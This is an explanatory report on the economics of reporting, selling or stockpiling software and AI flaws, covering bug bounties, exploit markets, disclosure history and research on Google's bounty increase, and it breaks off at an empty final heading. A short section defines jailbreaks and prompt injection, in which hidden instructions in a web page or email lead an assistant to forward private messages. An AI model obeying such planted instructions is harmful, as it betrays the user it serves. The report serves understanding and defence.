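# Incentives to Report or Stockpile Security Flaws in Software and AI Systems

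## Flaws, exploits and what a finder can do with them

A security flaw is a weakness that lets someone make software or an AI model do something its maker meant to prevent. In software, it is usually called a vulnerability. To do damage with a flaw, someone first has to work out an exploit, a method or program that uses the flaw to do something such as read private files or run the attacker's own code. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Patches normally come from the vendor, which here means whoever maintains the product: a company such as Google, the volunteers behind an open-source project, or an AI developer.

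Many of the people who find flaws do not work for the vendor. They include independent researchers, security firms, criminals and intelligence agencies. AI systems now find flaws too. Whether the vendor ever repairs a flaw depends largely on what the finder does with it, and money, law, deadlines and government policy all influence the finder's choice.

### A browser flaw, from report to patch

On February 11, 2026, researcher Shaheen Fazim reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. According to Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome vulnerability with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-2441)* (2026), it was in the part of Chrome that processes CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. It was a "use-after-free" flaw, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who fills that memory with other data before the program uses it again can change what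 the program does. Here, a specially built web page could run the attacker's code inside Chrome's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. Getting out of the sandbox generally takes another flaw, so serious attacks on browsers tend to combine several flaws in an "exploit chain."

Google builds Chrome from an open-source project, Chromium, and Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes how the project handles an outsider's report. At first only the reporter and a few people who need to know can read it. A member of the security team then triages the report, which means checking that the flaw can be reproduced, searching for earlier reports of it, rating its severity, working out which versions contain it, and assigning it to a developer. The developer writes the fix, usually with a test to catch the mistake if it returns. The security team then decides whether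 to copy the fix into the version the public already runs or let it wait for a later release. A panel sets any reward for the reporter. When the fix ships, the flaw receives a CVE number, a shared identifier for the flaw, and the release notes credit the finder. The full report normally becomes public fourteen weeks after the developer marks the flaw as fixed.

That route can take weeks. Chromium's *Severity guidelines* set a target of seven days or less when there is evidence that someone is already exploiting a flaw, whatever its severity rating. Fazim's flaw met that condition because Google knew an exploit was in circulation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Google Chrome security advisory (AV26-130)* (2026) dates Google's notice of the fix to February 13, two days after the report.

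This was a zero-day. Strictly, the term means a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about and so has not patched. News reports use it more loosely for any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch came out. In that looser sense, International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counted eight Chrome zero-days by early November 2026 and eight in all of 2025.

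A patch protects users only once it is running on their machines. Chrome usually downloads updates automatically but applies them only when the user restarts it, and some people leave a browser open for weeks. Anyone who put off the December 1, 2026 update lacked fixes for 229 flaws, 21 of them critical, according to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026). Makers of other browsers that use Chromium's code also have to ship the fixes, as Vivaldi and Opera did for Fazim's flaw.

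The delay matters because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in any company's software, has seen attackers study patches and quickly work out the full details that vendors tried to withhold. The team considers making a fix public in source code to be usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if the change isn't labeled as a security fix.

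### The finder's five options

Fazim chose to **report privately**. Users gain most from this, provided the vendor acts. The vendor gets expert work that it did not have to commission, and the finder gets credit and sometimes a payment. Reporting takes time from the finder and the vendor's engineers, and users stay exposed without knowing it until the patch arrives. If the vendor does not act on the report, they stay exposed indefinitely. Google's researchers worked for over a decade under an arrangement that let vendors set the timing, and Project Zero recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

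A finder can instead **publish** the details for everyone, which is called full disclosure. This puts immediate pressure on the vendor and lets users protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the affected feature. It also gives attackers the same information on the same day, though how much this helps them is disputed. Project Zero, which publishes when a vendor misses its deadline, argues that releasing a few unpatched flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports typically cover one link of an exploit chain, and anyone able to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. The team is defending its own practice, and its argument depends on exploits staying hard to build.

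A finder can **sell** a flaw in three kinds of market. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) describes a white market, where identified parties trade flaws legally so that vendors can fix them, a black market of criminals, and a gray market in between, where sales are legal but anonymous and the buyers, often governments, may want the flaw for attack. A white-market sale amounts to a private report with a payment attached. In the other two markets, the finder may earn far more, but the buyer gains a way to exploit the software and everyone who runs it carries the risk. Buyers who mean to attack pay for secrecy, because a patch destroys most of the flaw's value to them. The seller therefore has to prove quickly that the flaw is real without giving it away. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* retells researcher Charlie Miller's story of an acquaintance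 who lost a sale because the vendor patched the flaw during price negotiations.

Some finders **use** the flaw themselves to steal or spy, keeping the whole benefit while their victims bear the loss. Each use is a risk for the attacker, because a defender who catches the attack can report the flaw to the vendor. Attackers therefore have a reason to hurry once a flaw is close to discovery or already patched. Arghire (2026), in *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days*, described several espionage groups adopting the same ready-made exploit kit in "opportunistic, rushed deployments."

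The last option is to **stay silent**. A finder may not have time to write a report, or may fear a lawsuit. Silence requires nothing of the finder, and it doesn't harm users if no one else ever finds the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body that mediates between finders and vendors, acknowledges that many flaws may never be exploited, but points out that adversaries can discover a flaw regardless of what the finder and vendor agree. Staying silent in order to use the flaw later is called stockpiling, which governments do for spying and attack.

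### Why private choices can leave the public worse off

A deal between a finder and a buyer or vendor affects people who take no part in it. Economists call such effects externalities. Suppose a flaw exposes ten million users to an expected loss of 50 cents each, or $5 million in all. Fixing it would cost the vendor $100,000, while the bad publicity from doing nothing would cost it $50,000. The vendor offers the finder $20,000, and a buyer who will keep the flaw secret offers $200,000. If the finder and the vendor each consider only their own finances, the finder sells to the buyer, the vendor has no reason to look for the flaw, and the users bear the expected $5 million loss.

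Four cents from each user would raise $400,000, enough to outbid the secret buyer and pay for the repair. Nobody collects that money because the users do not know the flaw exists, and even if they did, each would do best to let the others pay. This is the free-rider problem, which Zrahia gives as one reason for governments to step in. Another is that customers cannot tell secure products from insecure ones. They therefore will not pay extra for security, and a vendor that spends heavily on it has trouble earning the money back.

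A flaw in shared code can put users of many products at risk. In November 2026 Google patched another exploited flaw in Chrome, this time in libxslt, a library from 1999 that handles XML, a common data format. Safari's browser engine has used the same library. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* quotes Arni Hardarson, the researcher Google credited with the report, as saying that other software running libxslt could also be vulnerable, depending on the version and how the product uses it. Mitchell (2026), in *Google credits Melbourne researcher for Chrome flaw*, traces the mistake to 2002, so anyone who looked in the right place could have found it for more than two decades. Knowledge of a flaw is also what economists call non-rival, meaning that one party can have it without depriving another of it. A finder who keeps a flaw secret cannot stop others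 from discovering it.

The finder also cannot tell whether attackers are already using a flaw. Hardarson did not know that they were when reporting this one. Published accounts disagree about who reported the exploited flaw. According to Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026), Google's release notes credit both Hardarson, who reported it on October 12, and an anonymous person who reported it on November 6. International Business Times Australia credits only the anonymous reporter and says Hardarson reported a second flaw in the same component. If Infobae is right, Google patched the flaw four weeks after the first report and three days after the second. That would fit Hardarson's account, in which Google moved quickly once it had found evidence of attacks. A vendor with a long queue may treat a flaw as urgent only when someone can show that it is already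 harming users.

### From closed lists to coordinated disclosure

The argument over whether to discuss weaknesses openly is older than computers. Duo starts its timeline in 1853 with a treatise on locks, whose author held that discussing their faults openly would lead to better locks. Computer specialists at first tended to keep flaws secret. Zardoz, a mailing list that began in 1989, admitted only selected members, and the more cautious of them only hinted at new flaws for fear that full instructions would leak. In the flyingpenguin blog post *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a practitioner recalls that people traded flaws privately for years, until the public mailing list Bugtraq, which started in 1993, made reporting so easy that the trade died away. This is one person's memory, and the same post records disagreement about when open discussion began.

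Researchers published flaws partly because some vendors ignored or belittled private reports. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* describes how the L0pht, a hacker group, mocked Microsoft for dismissing a flaw as "entirely theoretical." Vendors also had reason to complain about short notice. The same article reports that the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski gave Microsoft 24 hours before publishing a flaw in Internet Explorer 5.5 that could let an attacker read, write and run files on a PC.

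Around 2000, several people tried to write rules for disclosing flaws. A researcher who went by "rain forest puppy" drafted RFPolicy, which gave vendors five working days to answer a report and encouraged the finder to publish if they did not. It asked vendors only to stay in touch and set no deadline for a fix. That November, CERT/CC, which had published only especially serious flaws, began publishing the rest as well. Others thought the public still had to wait too long, and in 2002 they founded the Full Disclosure mailing list.

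Attackers could reuse published exploit code. In 2002 David Litchfield demonstrated an exploit for database software at the Black Hat security conference. He later realized that his code might have served as a template for Slammer, a worm that, according to Duo, infected 75,000 victims within minutes. Litchfield came to doubt that releasing sample code was always worthwhile.

Most of the industry has since settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. Microsoft adopted the name in 2010 to replace "responsible disclosure." CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects the older term as too vague, because the responsible goal is to get users a fix and telling the vendor may not achieve it. Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014, gave vendors a fixed 90-day deadline. In 2009 Miller and fellow researchers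 Alex Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi had also raised the question of pay, declaring "No More Free Bugs" and objecting that vendors were profiting from days or weeks of unpaid work. The slogan fed a wider discussion of bug bounties, which are standing offers by vendors to pay outsiders for valid reports. A bounty usually goes to the first person to report a flaw, so a finder who waits may earn nothing.

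Coordination works only while everyone involved keeps the secret. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and arranged for many vendors to release patches on the same day, but the details leaked before he could present them. In the fall of 2026, leaks affected one research firm, Calif, twice in two months. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), details of a flaw in the programming language PHP leaked before the agreed date, which forced a hurried release, and Calif then disclosed a flaw in Java early because word of that one had leaked too. Oracle and the OpenJDK project, which maintain Java, shipped fixes the same afternoon.

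### Flaws in AI models, and knowledge with two uses

AI models have similar flaws. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for building a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. An AI assistant asked to summarize that material follows the hidden instructions against the user's wishes, perhaps by forwarding private messages. Whoever discovers one of these methods has the same five options as the finder of a browser flaw, although the vendor may have no single faulty line of code to correct.

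In both fields, fixing a flaw and exploiting it require largely the same knowledge. A working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw deserves attention, and a skilled reader can work out a flaw from its patch. In October 2026 the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to join three Chrome flaws into a chain that ran code on Windows computers. The work took six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), and Google has fixed all three flaws. A spy agency or a criminal gang could have done the same work and told no one. Whether such a discovery leads to a patch or an attack depends on who makes it and what they stand to gain or lose from each.

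## What a finder gains by reporting, selling or keeping a flaw

### Adding up each choice

Suppose someone has found a serious flaw and is deciding what to do with it. The hours spent finding it are gone either way, so only the gains and costs still to come should affect the decision. For a private report to a vendor with a bug bounty, they add up like this:

Value of reporting = (bounty × chance of being first and accepted) + reputation − effort of reporting

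The chance is there because a vendor usually pays nothing for a duplicate and may reject a report for other reasons. Reputation covers public credit and the work it can lead to. For a sale to a buyer who will keep the flaw secret, the sum is:

Value of selling = expected payments − commission − effort of building the exploit − legal risk − moral cost

Buyers may pay in instalments and stop if the vendor patches the flaw, so a sale is worth only the payments likely to arrive. A broker takes a commission, which Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, estimates at about 15% to 17% based on what two former brokers said. Legal risk is the chance of prosecution or a lawsuit multiplied by the loss it would cause. Moral cost is how much money the finder would give up to avoid helping the buyer attack someone.

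Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing and regularly sells exploits, described some drawbacks of selling in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*. Payment can take up to six months, and the seller isn't allowed to talk about the flaw, so a sale earns no public reputation. Schneier argues in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that hunting for flaws made everyone safer when the main reward was notoriety, because that reward encouraged disclosure.

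In this example with invented numbers, the vendor offers $50,000, and the finder has an 80% chance of reporting the flaw first and having the report accepted. A secret buyer offers $150,000 in three equal instalments, due on delivery, after three months and after six months. The flaw has an 80% chance of surviving each three-month period without a patch, so the expected payments are $50,000, $40,000 and $32,000.

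| | Report | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected payment | $40,000 | $122,000 |
| Commission (15%) | none | −$18,300 |
| Reputation | +$15,000 | none |
| Effort still needed | −$5,000 | −$30,000 |
| Legal risk | none | −$10,000 |
| Total before moral cost | $50,000 | $63,700 |

The buyer's price is three times the bounty, but selling is worth only $13,700 more than reporting. A finder who would give up more than that to keep a clear conscience does better to report. For other finders, the vendor could make reporting the better choice by raising the bounty to just over $67,000, still less than half the buyer's price. Faster patching would have the same effect if it cut the flaw's chance of surviving each three months to below about 67%, because the later instalments would then be too doubtful to make the sale worthwhile. Competition among finders has a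 mixed effect, since when more people search the same code, a report is more likely to be a duplicate, but a secret flaw is also less likely to stay secret.

Keeping a flaw quiet has an expected gain of zero, so it is the best choice when the expected gains from reporting and selling are both negative. A minor flaw with a $500 bounty, a 50% chance of payment and $1,000 in paperwork costs will probably go unreported. A finder may also risk waiting for a better offer or a second flaw that completes an exploit chain.

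### Why flaws are hard to sell

The table assumes that the finder has a buyer and an agreed price. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), Charlie Miller recounts how hard it was to get either. Miller, who had worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA) for five years, found a remotely exploitable flaw in a common Linux program in 2005. A dispute with the NSA over whether the flaw was classified delayed any sale until July 2006. A friend's company then offered it to government agencies for a 10% cut. One organization offered $10,000, and another agreed to $80,000 so readily that Miller suspected the price was too low.

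The buyer would pay Miller $80,000 only if the exploit worked against a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed over the exploit so that the buyer could try to adapt it. After more than two weeks without a decision, he grew nervous and settled for $50,000 with no conditions. The check arrived in September.

Miller faced a problem that economists call Arrow's information paradox. A buyer cannot judge information without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it. A demonstration doesn't solve the problem, because the seller may have rigged the computer if it is their own, and the buyer can record and copy an attack that runs on the buyer's computer.

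Even a short description of a flaw can reveal enough for a buyer to find it. Miller's example is WU-FTPD, a file-transfer server. Suppose a seller says the flaw can be exploited before login and is a stack overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The buyer then only has to search the small amount of code that runs before login for that one kind of mistake.

Miller considered several defenses against cheating. A seller can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file without revealing its contents, to prove later who had the exploit first. Miller did this in a bogus message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, which established a claim but couldn't force anyone to pay. The two sides could also meet in person. The buyer would install fresh software on the seller's computer, and the seller would attack it over a cable and then take the computer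 home. This is slow and expensive, and a seller with specially modified hardware could still cheat. As a last resort, a cheated seller can publish the flaw, making it worthless to both sides.

Buyers have a problem too. They pay most for exclusive rights, but a seller cannot forget the flaw and might secretly sell it again.

Prices were almost impossible to judge. Estimates Miller collected of a fair price for a flaw in Internet Explorer ranged from $5,000 to $250,000. The failed sale mentioned in the previous section involved an acquaintance's flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint. Miller guessed that a company might pay $20,000. Offers started at $5,000, and a security company eventually agreed to $12,000. By then Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

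A bug bounty avoids some of these difficulties. The vendor still sees the flaw before paying, but it publishes its rules and will want more reports from the same people, so it has a reason not to cheat them. It also doesn't need the flaw to stay secret permanently, because it plans to fix it. The secret market has become better organized since 2007, and Schneier names large defense contractors among the companies involved. Go-betweens trusted by both sides can ease the paradox, which is one reason sellers give them part of the price.

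### Other ways to organize the trade

In 2005 the researcher Rainer Böhme gave a talk in Berlin on what a zero-day exploit is worth. The abstract, 22C3's *Vulnerability markets*, calls the market "neither structured nor liquid." Miller lists the five kinds of market that Böhme proposed:

- In a **bug challenge**, a vendor offers a reward to anyone who can find a flaw in its product. Modern bug bounties are of this kind.
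- In a **bug auction**, the vendor's reward changes over time. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, builds on a proposal by Stuart Schechter for such rewards. If the reward climbs until someone claims it, a high unclaimed reward is a sign that the product is hard to break, so customers can use it to compare products.
- A **vulnerability broker** collects flaws and passes the information to a group of clients or to the public. In Böhme's sense, this includes bodies such as CERT/CC that pay nothing.
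- An **exploit derivative** is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a particular security event happens, such as the discovery of a flaw in a named product. A finder could buy contracts, publish the flaw and collect.
- **Cyber-insurance** pays companies for losses from attacks. It does not pay finders, but an insurer that charges less for safer software gives customers a reason to demand it.

Derivatives would get around Arrow's paradox, because the finder would never have to show the flaw to a buyer. Miller saw two obstacles: such a market would need many traders, and they would watch one another. If a well-known expert on Oracle's databases began buying contracts on Oracle flaws, others would buy too and push up the price.

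Paying finders does not help users if the payer misuses the flaws it buys. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, studied companies such as iDefense, which paid for flaws and warned their own subscribers. In their model, one company sets a reward for finders and a subscription fee for users. An honest finder and an attacker then race to discover a single flaw. After protecting its subscribers, the company gains by leaking the flaw to everyone else, because exposing non-subscribers makes a subscription more valuable and lets the company charge more. The most profitable fee leaves two-thirds of users without protection.

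They compared this with a body like CERT/CC, which pays finders nothing, waits for a patch where it can, and then informs everyone for free. Users almost always lose more under the company that leaks. This can hold even when nobody volunteers reports and the public body has nothing to pass on. If rules stop the company from leaking, it does better than the public body only when voluntary reports are scarce. A publicly funded body that pays for flaws and shares the information with every user does best of all.

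Kannan and Telang's finding against unregulated markets depends heavily on the leaks, which they infer from the company's incentives. Neither a vendor that runs a bounty on its own product nor an exploit broker has a reason to leak flaws. But the broker's customers gain from leaving users unprotected, so the wider worry about private buyers still applies to brokers.

### The race to find a flaw first

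A bounty can also influence who searches for flaws and how hard. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model this as a race. The players are a vendor, expert researchers who report what they find, attackers who exploit what they find, and less skilled researchers who look only for minor flaws. The vendor moves first, choosing when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and for minor flaws. The others see these choices and then simultaneously decide how hard to search.

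Only the first to reach a severe flaw gains anything. A researcher who wins receives the bounty p and a reputation worth r. An attacker who wins receives W, the expected profit from every use of the flaw, including selling an exploit for it. Each searcher starts with an equal chance of winning, which then rises or falls with that person's effort compared with the average rival's. Larger rewards lead to more effort. Let K be the probability that a severe flaw remains in the released software, and let both sides have the same search cost c. The chance that an attacker gets there first is then:

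A = m/(n + m) × [1 + nK(W − r − p) / (c(n + m)(n + m − 1))]

If the two sides' rewards are equal, the part in parentheses, W − r − p, is zero, and the attackers' chance is their share of the searchers. Raising p makes researchers search harder, so they win more of the races against attackers. Attackers search as hard as before in this version of the model, but in Kannan and Telang's model they search less, because a flaw is more likely to be gone before they reach it.

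If L is the vendor's loss when an attacker wins and R is the value of releasing the software, the vendor's expected profit is:

Profit = R − K × [A × L + (1 − A) × p] − costs from minor flaws

The vendor swaps some of its risk of a large loss for a smaller, predictable expense. In another invented example, there are five researchers and five attackers, K is 0.5, c is $20,000, W is $200,000, r is $50,000 and L is $800,000. With no bounty, attackers are first 60% of the time. The most profitable bounty is $115,000, which cuts that to 52%. The vendor's expected cost from severe flaws falls only slightly, from about $241,700 to $237,100, because the vendor now pays for reports it would sometimes have received for free.

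With equal search costs, the formula for the best bounty is:

p = ½(L + W − r) − c(n + m)(n + m − 1) / (2mK)

A $100,000 rise in the attackers' gain therefore raises the best bounty by only $50,000. The formula contains a half because a higher bounty both reduces what the vendor saves when a researcher beats an attacker and makes the vendor pay out more often. Each extra dollar of reputation lets the vendor cut the bounty by 50 cents.

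A vendor can protect its users without outbidding governments for flaws. It needs only to help researchers find more flaws before others do, or to offer enough to a finder who sees other drawbacks in a secret sale. This answers an objection to bug bounties from the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian, who argued in 2012 that vendors would never win a bidding war with the NSA, as Cluley reported in *Google and Microsoft can’t outbid the US govt* (2012). Vendors and governments also often pay for different things. Ellis points out that a bounty may buy a single flaw, while a government pays for a complete exploit chain and for keeping it working as the software changes. Brokers' advertised prices can also be far above what they actually pay.

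The bounty that maximizes a vendor's profit can still exceed the attackers' gain. In the example, a vendor that stood to lose $1.2 million should offer $315,000, but one that stood to lose less than $570,000 should offer nothing, even if its users stood to lose millions. The model counts only the vendor's own losses, so the most profitable bounty can be far too small for the public.

In the model, a bounty program also leads the vendor to release software earlier, because flaws left in the product cost it less. Gal-Or and colleagues warn against assuming that real companies will behave this way. The effect can disappear if a vendor is slow to check reports or ship patches.

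### If researchers can become sellers

The model's most important simplification is that researchers always report and attackers always attack. Gal-Or and colleagues leave the study of people who switch sides to later work. The model therefore excludes the finder in the first example, who could choose between a vendor and a secret buyer. It counts exploit sales as part of W, but only attackers can make them.

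Whether people switch sides could matter more than how the bounty affects their effort. In the race with five people on each side, the $115,000 bounty lowered the attackers' chance of winning from 60% to 52%. If one researcher then started selling to secret buyers, there would be four researchers and six attackers, and the attackers' chance would rise to 62%, more than cancelling the bounty's benefit.

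A small increase in bounties could be very effective if several skilled people were close to indifferent between reporting and selling. It would do little if most researchers would never sell and most sellers would never report. A vendor trying to win over people with no scruples and little fear of the law might still have to come close to the secret buyer's price, minus the commission and a discount for the risk of missed payments. The formula for the best bounty does not show the prices at which finders would switch between selling and reporting.

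The number of honest researchers can also change. In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) model controls on spam reports. In one version of the model, researchers join until taking part is no longer worthwhile, so a higher bounty also attracts more people. How strongly real researchers respond to money has to be measured.

Another assumption is that attackers and bounty hunters look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research suggesting that the two groups use different techniques and tend to find different flaws. The less their searches overlap, the fewer flaws a bounty takes away from attackers. The results also depend on the numbers chosen. In the paper's main example, an attacker's gain is about three times a researcher's total reward, so attackers find most flaws first. Attackers are known to have exploited only a few percent of the flaws that become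 public, although that does not show how often they found a flaw first.

The model also assumes that attacks usually alert the vendor, so it treats the race as over once an attacker wins. This fits ransomware, because the attacker tells the victim about the attack when demanding a ransom. But a spy agency may use a flaw quietly for years, and a researcher can still find and report it during that time. A bounty can therefore also reduce how long governments can use exploits they already hold.

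## What higher bug bounties buy

The race model assumes that researchers search harder when the reward is larger. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the payment. If a vendor doubles its payments and receives reports of 20% more flaws, the elasticity is 0.2. If the elasticity is above 1, the number of flaws reported grows by a larger percentage than the payment per flaw.

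Elasticity is hard to measure because vendors do not change their rewards at random. A company may pay more because reports are falling, or because it has just released a product with many flaws. The most useful evidence comes from July 2024, when Google suddenly raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 after leaving its rewards almost unchanged since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the flaws reported before and after the increase. They did the study at Google Research, so they had the company's internal records but were also assessing their own employer's program.

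### Google's 2024 increase

The records run from January 2023 to December 2024 and contain 957 flaws from 487 researchers. Google's reviewers had confirmed each flaw as a vulnerability, and Wang and colleagues counted duplicates once. They left out anything connected with Google's research grants and in-person events. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools for finding flaws became popular in 2025 and other companies raised their rewards.

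The comparison group was two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same, one covering abuse of Google's services and the other its open-source software. In these programs, 199 researchers reported 367 flaws. A general surge of interest in bug hunting should have raised activity in all three programs, while an effect of the new rewards should appear only in the main one.

The main program's average rose from 35.4 flaws a month to 48.3, a 37% increase that chance alone would rarely produce. But the number might have been growing anyway. To check, Wang and colleagues used a regression discontinuity test. They fitted one straight line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the lines at July 2024. Steady growth alone would leave no gap, so a gap would suggest a sudden response to the money. They estimated a gap of 10 flaws a month,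 but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8 to +28. They also found no clear bend in the trend, which would have suggested a slower response.

These tests cannot establish that the higher rewards increased the total, though they may well have. The rise also disappeared when the team excluded flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own program and publicity in October 2024.

The results were clearer for the most valuable flaws, which Wang and colleagues identified by tier, severity and merit. A flaw's tier depends on which system it affects, and the top tier covers systems where a flaw could have global impact. Severity depends on what an attacker could do with the flaw. Reviewers label exceptional reports "high merit".

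| Type of flaw | Change in flaws per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The two top-tier percentages follow from other figures in the paper, which imply about six top-tier flaws in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after it. The interval is wide because the earlier period had so few flaws that one or two more would have changed the elasticity a great deal. The elasticity of 7.24 can't be used to predict what would happen if Google doubled the reward again.

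Still, the top tier passed the stricter test. Its gap at July 2024 was 2.3 flaws a month, and a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. The high-merit gap fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the high-severity gap fell well short. Valuable flaws did not increase significantly in the comparison programs.

### Why the elasticities differ so much

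Google's old rewards gave researchers little reason to attempt its best-protected systems. A flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers earned up to $31,337, whether it was in an ordinary application or one of the most sensitive. The maximum is now $75,000 for an ordinary application and $101,010 for one of the most sensitive. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers were already finding most of the easy flaws, so higher rewards could not bring in many more, but that researchers had spare capacity to look for difficult ones.

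Some of that capacity came from less valuable work. The share of flaws in ordinary Google applications fell by about half, which implies that their number fell from roughly ten a month to seven. Relabeling could explain part of this shift, because Google redrew the categories in its reward table when it raised the amounts. If reviewers then placed flaws in the higher tiers more readily, the top tier would have grown even if researchers found the same kinds of flaws as before. Relabeling is less likely to explain the rise in high-merit reports, because the merit label does not depend on the tier.

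The way elasticity is calculated also lowers it for broad groups of flaws. The calculation uses the average that Google actually paid, which rises when researchers report more valuable flaws, even if the advertised rewards stay the same. In the comparison programs, this average rose by 76% with no real change in the reward amounts. The more the average payment rises, the smaller the elasticity for the same increase in reports.

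The increase may not last. Reports of top-tier and high-merit flaws tapered off later in 2025, possibly because researchers had already found the more accessible ones. A higher reward may bring in a backlog of flaws that nobody had thought worth the effort, then fewer reports once the backlog is gone.

### Who found the extra flaws

Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 reported more top-tier and high-merit flaws after the change. About as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had.

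Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between professional and incidental researchers. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product, or look for flaws as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward makes little difference. Professionals earn much of their income from finding flaws and choose where to spend their time, so they have a reason to favor programs that pay more.

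None of the most productive newcomers had moved from another Google program. They may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case other vendors lost some of the reports Google gained, and the public benefited less than Google's figures suggest. Wang and colleagues had no data on what these newcomers did before, and they could not tell whether anyone had stopped selling flaws to secret buyers.

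### An earlier study found that money hardly mattered

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was only 0.1 to 0.2. Their data came from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations and employed Ng, and included more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. The median program received four valid reports a month, and the estimates imply that doubling the average bounty would have added only about half a report a month. Sridhar and Ng concluded that most researchers were motivated by experience, reputation or a wish to help, so a small company could benefit from a bounty program without paying much.

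The elasticity for all flaws at Google was 0.21, almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's estimate. Wang and colleagues found large responses only when they separated the most valuable flaws from the rest. Sridhar and Ng counted every valid report equally and had no reliable measure of severity. If a higher bounty had doubled the number of critical flaws reported but left a much larger number of minor ones unchanged, their count would barely have moved. For this reason, they thought their estimate was probably too low. HackerOne's managers also told them that the best researchers respond more to price than beginners do, which fits the Google results.

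The HackerOne estimate is also weaker evidence of cause and effect. Sridhar and Ng adjusted for some two-way influences, such as a high volume of reports slowing a company's repairs, but not for companies setting their bounties in response to the number of reports. If companies raise bounties when reports decline, the estimate will understate how much higher bounties increase reporting. Even their most detailed model left more than 60% of the variation in reports unexplained.

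They also found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, although the estimate is uncertain. This may be partly because some finders could sell elsewhere. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has suggested that some researchers compare a bounty with what criminals would pay, and a flaw that exposes bank accounts is easy to turn into money. But banks also spend heavily on security, so they may have fewer flaws to find.

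### What vendors pay

Bounties can be a bargain even if raising them brings in few extra reports. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of payments by Google and Mozilla. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. The programs accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each program cost less than $200,000 a year, which the researchers judged good value compared with hiring full-time security researchers. SecurityWeek put the advantage at anywhere from twofold to several hundredfold.

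Bounties are cheap partly because the vendor pays nothing for unsuccessful searches. Searchers do that work unpaid, and few of them could live on what they earned. Most people who received a reward from either browser's program had received only one.

Besides rewards, vendors pay platform fees and spend staff time sorting through reports. Sridhar and Ng cite a later analysis that put the average cost of a public program at $85,000 a year, excluding both. Programs open to everyone attract about ten times as many invalid reports as invitation-only programs. The value of a bounty also depends on whether the vendor's own engineers would have found the same flaws, which Wang and colleagues leave open.

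Total payments have grown quickly. HackerOne's customers had paid out $100 million by May 2020, half of it in the preceding year. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google paid more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40% more than in 2024. Apple also raised its rewards in 2025 and advertised them as the highest in the industry. Total payments are a poor measure of security because they depend on both the number of flaws and the price of each one. Google's higher rewards applied for only half of 2024 but all of 2025, which would have raised its spending even if researchers had found no more flaws.

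A better measure would be whether attackers do less damage, but the evidence on that is limited. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that companies with bounties had nine major breaches in 2019 and eight during the pandemic, while breaches at companies without bounties rose from 71 to 97. A fall of one breach could easily be chance, and companies that run bounties may take security more seriously in other ways.

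### More searchers, more duplicates

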